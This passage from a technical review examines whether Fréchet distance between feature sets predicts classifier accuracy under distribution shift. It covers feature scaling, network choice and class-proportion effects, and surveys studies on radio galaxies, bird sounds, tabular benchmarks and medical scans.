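On images from seven ImageNet generators, the new estimator and the linear extrapolation agreed closely at large sample sizes. The ordinary estimate was still noticeably higher in some cases, even with 300,000 images. The corrections take about two seconds or less to compute.

None of these experiments predicted a classifier's accuracy, and the correction is hardest to use on small test sets, where it is most needed. With 1,000 unlabelled scans and 512 features, it would mean extrapolating from subsets with about as many scans as features, or fewer. Making the sample sets the same size as the test set is easier and needs no assumption about how the bias shrinks as samples are added.

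### Scale, network and layer

Multiplying every feature by c multiplies FD by c², and the next layer's weights can cancel the change, so FD values from different networks aren't comparable. The same cancellation works for each feature separately, so dividing FD by the overall scale of the features wouldn't make the values comparable. Suppose a shift moves two features by 1 each, one that matters to the classifier and one that barely does. FD is 2. If the second feature is on a scale ten times as large, with a weight ten times as small, the classifier and its accuracy are the same, but FD is 101 and almost all of it comes from the feature that barely matters.

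Small differences in software can change the Fréchet distance. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored the same face generator with the TensorFlow and PyTorch versions of Inception-v3, which have the same architecture but different weights, and got FIDs of 5.30 and 3.69. They also cite evidence that resizing functions in common libraries distort images enough to affect FID.

The choice between the last two layers may matter less. The class scores are weighted sums of the penultimate features, plus a constant. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation between distances computed from the two layers over successive versions of a generator during training, but they warn that this may not hold for other generators. The distances themselves still differ, so a line fitted at one layer can't be used at the other.

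### What different features measure

The choice of network affects more than the scale of FD. Kabra and Balakrishnan tested this in *F?D* with 1,427 artificial faces. They edited each face to change one attribute, such as skin tone, hair length or whether it had a hat, then built pairs of image sets in which the share of faces with that attribute differed by 0 to 100 per cent. They computed FD between the sets using six networks.

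With Inception and SwAV, both trained on ImageNet, hats had the largest effect on FD, while wrinkles, frowns and face shape had very little. Networks trained on faces were much more sensitive to skin tone. One that classifies race, age and gender was also highly sensitive to hair length, probably because hair length correlates with gender in its training data. A network trained to recognise individuals was less sensitive to hair length, since people change their hair. In a second test, blurring the eyes barely changed FD for the two ImageNet networks, but CLIP was sensitive to blur in every part of the face.

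Kabra and Balakrishnan used only 1,000 images per set, which is less than the number of features in some of the networks, and they acknowledge that this biases FD. Every set was the same size, so comparisons between attributes within one network should still be roughly right.

Cetin, Schesch and colleagues (2024), in *Facial Image Feature Analysis and its Specialization for Fréchet Distance and Neighborhoods*, found even stranger orderings when they measured the distance from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, to 19 other image sets. With Inception features, portraits with small patches erased were further from the originals than photographs of cars were, and portraits turned upside down were closer than FFHQ, another collection of upright faces. With features from a network they trained only on faces, the upside-down portraits and the cars were far from the originals, and the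 portraits with erased patches were close.

These results support taking the features from the classifier under test, as Deng and Zheng did. Another network's features may respond strongly to changes that do not affect the classifier. They may also respond weakly to changes that do affect it, which is worse because FD could then stay small while accuracy falls. Even with the classifier's own features, FD may not track accuracy, because some of those features may barely affect the classifier's decisions.

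### Changed class proportions

The two-cluster classifier from the discussion of the Gaussian approximation illustrates how far FD can rise when only the class proportions change. It has one feature, distributed as N(−2, 1) in one class and N(2, 1) in the other, and a decision boundary at 0. The training data contain equal numbers of each class. In the test sets below, each class has the same feature distribution as in training, but one class is more common than the other.

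| Share of the larger class | Mean | Variance | FD | Accuracy in each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 0 | 97.7% |
| 70% | 0.8 | 4.36 | 0.66 | 97.7% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 3.56 | 1.56 | 97.7% |
| 90% | 1.6 | 2.44 | 3.01 | 97.7% |

For this classifier, a blur that merged the two classes and reduced accuracy to chance gave an FD of 1.53. A harmless change in class proportions to 80:20 gives a slightly higher FD. A curve fitted on blurred data would therefore predict about 50 per cent accuracy on the 80:20 test set, where the classifier's actual accuracy is 97.7 per cent.

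If the classifier is better at one class than the other, changing the class proportions changes accuracy, but FD doesn't show whether accuracy rises or falls. If the boundary moves to 1, accuracy is 99.9 per cent on the lower class and 84.1 per cent on the upper one, or 92.0 per cent overall with equal numbers of each. An 80:20 mix raises overall accuracy to 96.7 per cent if the lower class is more common and reduces it to 87.3 per cent if the upper one is. FD is 1.56 for both 80:20 mixes.

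Real features show the same effect. Cetin and colleagues compared subsets of CelebA-HQ with the whole collection, using rescaled distances. With Inception features, the distance was 0.87 for men, 0.34 for women, 0.43 for older people and 0.12 for younger people. The distance to FFHQ was 0.99, so selecting only the men moved the features almost as far as switching to a different collection. With the network trained on faces, the distance was 1.06 for men and 1.02 for FFHQ.

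Kynkäänniemi and colleagues lowered FID without improving the images by selecting generated images so that Inception's predicted classes occurred in the same proportions as for real images. FID fell by 8 to 11 per cent on five collections. When they selected images to minimise FID directly, it fell from 5.30 to 1.78 for faces, again with no clear visible improvement.

Deng and Zheng's sample sets all had the same class proportions, so the line they fitted between Fréchet distance and accuracy could not account for changes in those proportions. Varying the proportions before editing the images would at least show how much scatter these changes add around the line. But a line based on Fréchet distance alone still could not distinguish a change in class proportions from a shift that lowers accuracy.

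### Checks before using a fitted line

Each sample set should be a random subset with as many items as the test set, even when more labelled items are available. If the test set has fewer items than the layer has features, a layer with fewer features is a better choice.

Drawing many subsets the size of the test set from held-out data with the training distribution, and computing the FD of each from the training set, gives a baseline for FD without a shift. The data must be held out because a network's features can differ between images it has trained on and new ones. If the test set's FD falls within the baseline range, there is no detectable change in the features' mean or covariance, though accuracy may still have fallen. An FD above that range could reflect a change in class proportions, so that is the next thing to check.

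Each model needs its own regression, as in Guillory and colleagues' experiments. A retrained model needs a new one, since retraining can change the scale of the features and what they represent. The layer, software and image resizing must be the same for the training data, sample sets and test set.

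## Studies in astronomy, audio, tables and medical images

Researchers in several applied fields have compared FD with a model's performance. Some of the correlations are strong, but most come from few datasets or from shifts made by changing a single setting. In the experiments described here, no one fits a rule on some shifts and then uses it to predict accuracy on a new one. Several of the experiments measure something other than a fixed classifier's accuracy on new data, such as the benefit of extra training images.

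### Shifts made by changing one setting

Astronomers classify many radio galaxies as FRI, which usually fade towards their edges, or FRII, which usually get brighter. Labels are scarce because labelling requires expert knowledge. MiraBest, the largest public set of labelled images for this task, has 1,256 galaxies, while the Radio Galaxy Zoo catalogue has about 100,000 sources. In *Radio Galaxy Zoo*, Slijepcevic, Scaife and colleagues (2022) tested whether a classifier could learn from both datasets.

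They used FixMatch, a semi-supervised method that trains on labelled and unlabelled images together. If the network assigns a class a probability of at least 95 per cent for a lightly altered copy of an unlabelled image, FixMatch uses that class as the label and trains the network to predict it for a heavily altered copy.

With 50 labels and no unlabelled images, the network was 76.2 per cent accurate. Adding unlabelled images from MiraBest raised this to 80.8 per cent, but adding images from Radio Galaxy Zoo lowered it to 75.5 per cent. Slijepcevic and colleagues therefore looked for a quick way to tell whether a set of unlabelled images would help.

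They trained a network on all the MiraBest labels, passed both collections through it, and computed the FD between the outputs of its last convolutional layer. They varied the minimum size for including a Radio Galaxy Zoo source, because many of these sources are too small to show any structure. FD fell as this cutoff rose and reached its minimum at 28 arcseconds. Up to that cutoff, accuracy was lower when FD was higher, with a Pearson correlation of magnitude 0.92. They needed 30 training runs to get a clear result.

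The FD in this experiment compares the labelled and unlabelled parts of the training data. The test images always came from MiraBest, like the labelled ones, so the correlation is useful for choosing which unlabelled images to add, but not for predicting the finished classifier's accuracy on Radio Galaxy Zoo.

Besides changing FD, a higher cutoff leaves fewer images and may change the mix of classes. In a separate experiment, Slijepcevic and colleagues removed galaxies of one class from the unlabelled MiraBest images. Accuracy fell as the classes became less balanced, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.85 depending on which class they removed. Radio Galaxy Zoo is probably quite unbalanced, so class proportions could explain part of the correlation with FD. When only one setting varies, anything that changes steadily with it will correlate strongly with accuracy. Slijepcevic and colleagues conclude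 that FD could help narrow down which unlabelled datasets to use but is too noisy to replace training and testing.

A larger experiment, on image retrieval, has a similar weakness. Deep metric learning trains a network to give similar features to images of the same class, so that it can find matching images even for classes it never saw in training. Researchers usually test these networks on one fixed split of the classes into training and test sets. In *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning*, Milbich, Sinha and colleagues (2021) used FD to make a series of harder splits. They used three image collections (birds, cars and products sold online) and took the features from a ResNet-50 classifier.

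1. Find the training classes whose mean features are closer to the test set's mean than to the training set's, and the test classes for which the reverse is true.
2. Swap them, so that each class joins the set it resembles more.
3. Repeat until swapping no longer increases the distance.
4. Remove the classes in each set that are closest to the other set, keeping at least half of the original data.

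The study used nine splits for birds and eight each for cars and products, and trained networks with eight methods on every split. The main score was the share of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class. This share fell steadily as the Fréchet distance rose, for every method and collection.

This is good evidence that FD can order shifts by difficulty, but the splits were made to increase FD, and making them changes other things too. Swapping gathers similar classes in the test set, which probably makes them harder to tell apart even for a network that copes well with the shift. Removing classes leaves less varied training data. Each split also requires a newly trained network, so the results come from different classifiers.

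FD between the standard training and test sets was 8.6 for the cars benchmark and 52.6 for the birds benchmark. Between random samples with the same classes, it was 2.3 for cars and 4.9 for birds. Milbich and colleagues suggest that the larger shift in the standard birds split explains why networks have consistently scored lower on birds than on cars. They also warn that FD values from different datasets may not be comparable, which weakens this explanation.

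### Comparisons across separate datasets

Datasets collected in different places are a harder test because they differ in many ways at once. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* covers seven sets of field recordings. The training recordings are typically high-quality and feature one bird, while the test recordings come from fixed microphones that also pick up background noise and overlapping calls.

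The researchers computed the FD between five-second training and test clips for each species, then averaged the distances across species. They took the features from Perch v2, a separate audio network, so all seven distances are on the same scale. They compared these distances with the benefit of adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to mislead it.

The Spearman correlation between FD and the improvement was 0.75 when the alterations targeted the network's features and 0.43 when they targeted its outputs. With only seven datasets, a correlation of at least 0.75, positive or negative, would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

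A large improvement from adversarial training doesn't imply that the original network did badly. The published figures also let us compare FD with ordinary performance, measured by how well the network ranks clips that contain a species above those that don't. For a ConvNeXt network with ordinary training, the Spearman correlation between FD and this score across the seven test sets is only −0.14. The UHH set had the second-smallest FD but the lowest score (0.24), and NBP had the third-largest FD but the highest score (0.68). The sets contain different species, some of which are probably harder to recognise regardless of any shift.

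Sampling error may also have affected the distances. The researchers included any species with at least 20 clips in both sets and used at most 500 per set. The upward bias in FD is largest for the rarest species, so it could change the order of the seven datasets.

The largest comparison on tabular data, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023), covers 15 prediction tasks in which the test data come from a different group of people or institutions than the training data. In one task, a model predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital within 30 days, and is tested on patients admitted from a different source than the training patients.

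For each task, they trained a multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) on the original group. They passed unseen rows from both groups through it and computed the FD between the two sets of features. They called this the Fréchet Dataset Distance (FDD). The FDD had no clear relation to the drop in accuracy. Its Spearman correlation with the drops they list for a tuned tree-based model is 0.01 over the 15 tasks. Six of the tasks illustrate the problem.

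| Task | FDD | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| High blood lead in children | 0.01 | 5.1 |
| Repayment of a home-equity loan | 0.73 | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance | 4.06 | 14.5 |
| Answers to school exercises | 1,137 | 34.5 |
| Unemployment | 13.4 million | 1.3 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 47.0 billion | 3.4 |

The very wide range of values suggests that much of the variation comes from the scale of the features. Each task has its own network, so the comparison has the same flaw as Guillory and colleagues' plots that pooled different networks. The accuracy figures in the table also come from a different type of model. The result is strong evidence against comparing FDD across tasks, but weak evidence on whether FD would rank several shifts correctly for one classifier.

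Changes in class proportions tracked the drop in accuracy more closely, with a correlation of about 0.7. In the loan task, for example, eight of the twelve models tested had the same two accuracies, 74.5 per cent on the original group and 43.1 per cent on the new one. The drop of 31.4 points matches the change in class proportions, as would happen if these models gave every applicant the same answer, because their accuracy would then be the share of applicants for whom that answer is right. The same pattern appears in the blood-lead task, where all twelve models scored 97.1 and 92.0 per cent. Someone with an unlabelled test set can't measure this change in proportions directly.

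In *TabMF*, Kamel, Atienza and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger correlation on nine of the TableShift tasks. They took networks pretrained to predict labels in many synthetic tables, then trained them to represent a whole dataset as a single vector. The training rewarded similar vectors for altered samples of the same table and different vectors for different tables.

For each task, Kamel and colleagues measured the cosine distance between the original group and the new one. This distance depends on the angle between two vectors. Its Spearman correlation with the average drop in accuracy was 0.933 for one version of the network and 0.917 for the other, which is the smallest nonzero difference possible with nine tasks and no ties. A rough 95 per cent interval for the higher correlation runs from 0.7 to 0.99. The researchers don't claim either version is better on this test.

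The method cannot estimate accuracy on an unlabelled test set, because the network needs the labels of both groups as input. These labels may give it an advantage over FDD by revealing the changes in class proportions that often accompany large drops in accuracy. It also has the advantage of using a single network for all nine tasks, which puts the distances on a common scale. Kamel and colleagues didn't compute FD from the same network, so the separate effects of the labels, the common scale and the learned vectors are unknown.

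### FDD as a measure of concept shift

Gardner and colleagues present FDD as a measure of concept shift, a change in p(y|x). Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) describe it the same way in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, which evaluates a pretrained network for tables. This description is doubtful because the formula contains only features. Labels affect FDD indirectly, through the training of the network, but those labels all come from the original group.

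Like any FD, FDD misses a pure concept shift and can rise under a pure covariate shift. This fits Gardner and colleagues' results, in which FDD had a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with their measure of covariate shift across the 15 tasks. Two intensive-care tasks with values in the tens of billions largely determine that figure, but the Spearman correlation calculated from the published values for all 15 tasks is still 0.84, so the two measures rank the tasks similarly.

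Gardner and colleagues take the correlation of 0.99 as tentative evidence that covariate shift causes most of the accuracy loss not explained by class proportions and original accuracy. This doesn't follow, because neither of the two correlated measures includes accuracy on the new data, and neither was clearly related to the accuracy drop. They warn that all their measures of shift are approximate and can't show which kind of shift caused a change in performance.

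Cheng and colleagues list FDD values of 2,116.63, 1.30 and 0.10 for three TableShift datasets. They probably copied these from Gardner and colleagues instead of recalculating them, because the values are identical even though Cheng and colleagues reduced each dataset to about 50,000 rows.

For six other datasets, they use a method that does separate the two kinds of shift. Let R_P(x) be the model's expected loss at input x in the original data P, and R_Q(x) its expected loss at the same input in the new data Q. Let S be a distribution of inputs that occur in both. The change in average loss is then

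E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first and last terms measure the effect of changing the inputs. The middle term compares the losses at the same inputs, so it is zero if p(y|x) has not changed. Estimating the middle term requires labels from the new data, as does estimating Chen and Xia's concept term.

### Fixed features for medical images

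In *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)*, Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2024) describe each medical image by 464 predefined measurements of its brightness and texture instead of features from a neural network. They take some from the original image and others from filtered versions that separate fine detail from broad patterns. These measurements are easier to interpret than a network's features, so a radiologist can see which properties of the images have changed.

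They standardise each measurement using its mean and standard deviation in a reference dataset, then compute

FRD = log √FD = ½ log FD

The square root and logarithm leave Spearman correlations unchanged, but the choice of reference dataset matters. In the earlier example of N(0, 1) and N(3, 4), FD is 10 if the first distribution is the reference and 2.5 if the second is. With natural logarithms, FRD is 1.15 in the first case and 0.46 in the second.

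A preliminary version rescaled each measurement separately within each dataset, so that its values had the same minimum and maximum in both. If a new scanner had doubled every value of a measurement, the rescaling would have hidden the change. Rescaling both datasets against one reference fixes this.

Konz and colleagues tested FRD on four collections of scans: breast MRI from two makes of scanner, brain MRI from two types of sequence, and both MRI and CT of the lower spine and of the abdomen. One experiment involved image translation, in which a network converts, for example, an MRI scan into an image that resembles a CT scan. They report that FRD correlated better than other image distances, including the Fréchet Inception Distance, with performance on tasks such as outlining organs. They also found MMD less effective on the same measurements, so avoiding the Gaussian approximation did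 not help there.

For image translation, the distance is measured between converted images and real ones from the target domain, and performance is measured by training a model on the real images and testing it on the converted ones. A poor conversion can easily increase the distance and reduce performance. Unconverted scans from a new hospital might not show the same relation between distance and performance.

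Konz and colleagues also used the measurements to detect individual images from an unfamiliar domain, by their distance from the mean of a reference dataset. Detecting that a scan came from a different machine doesn't show how much accuracy a diagnostic model will lose. FRD is the same for every model applied to the same scans, even if one model stays accurate on scans from the new machine and another doesn't. Predicting accuracy from FRD would therefore require a separate line for each model, fitted on labelled scans from several domains, but each of the four collections covers only two.
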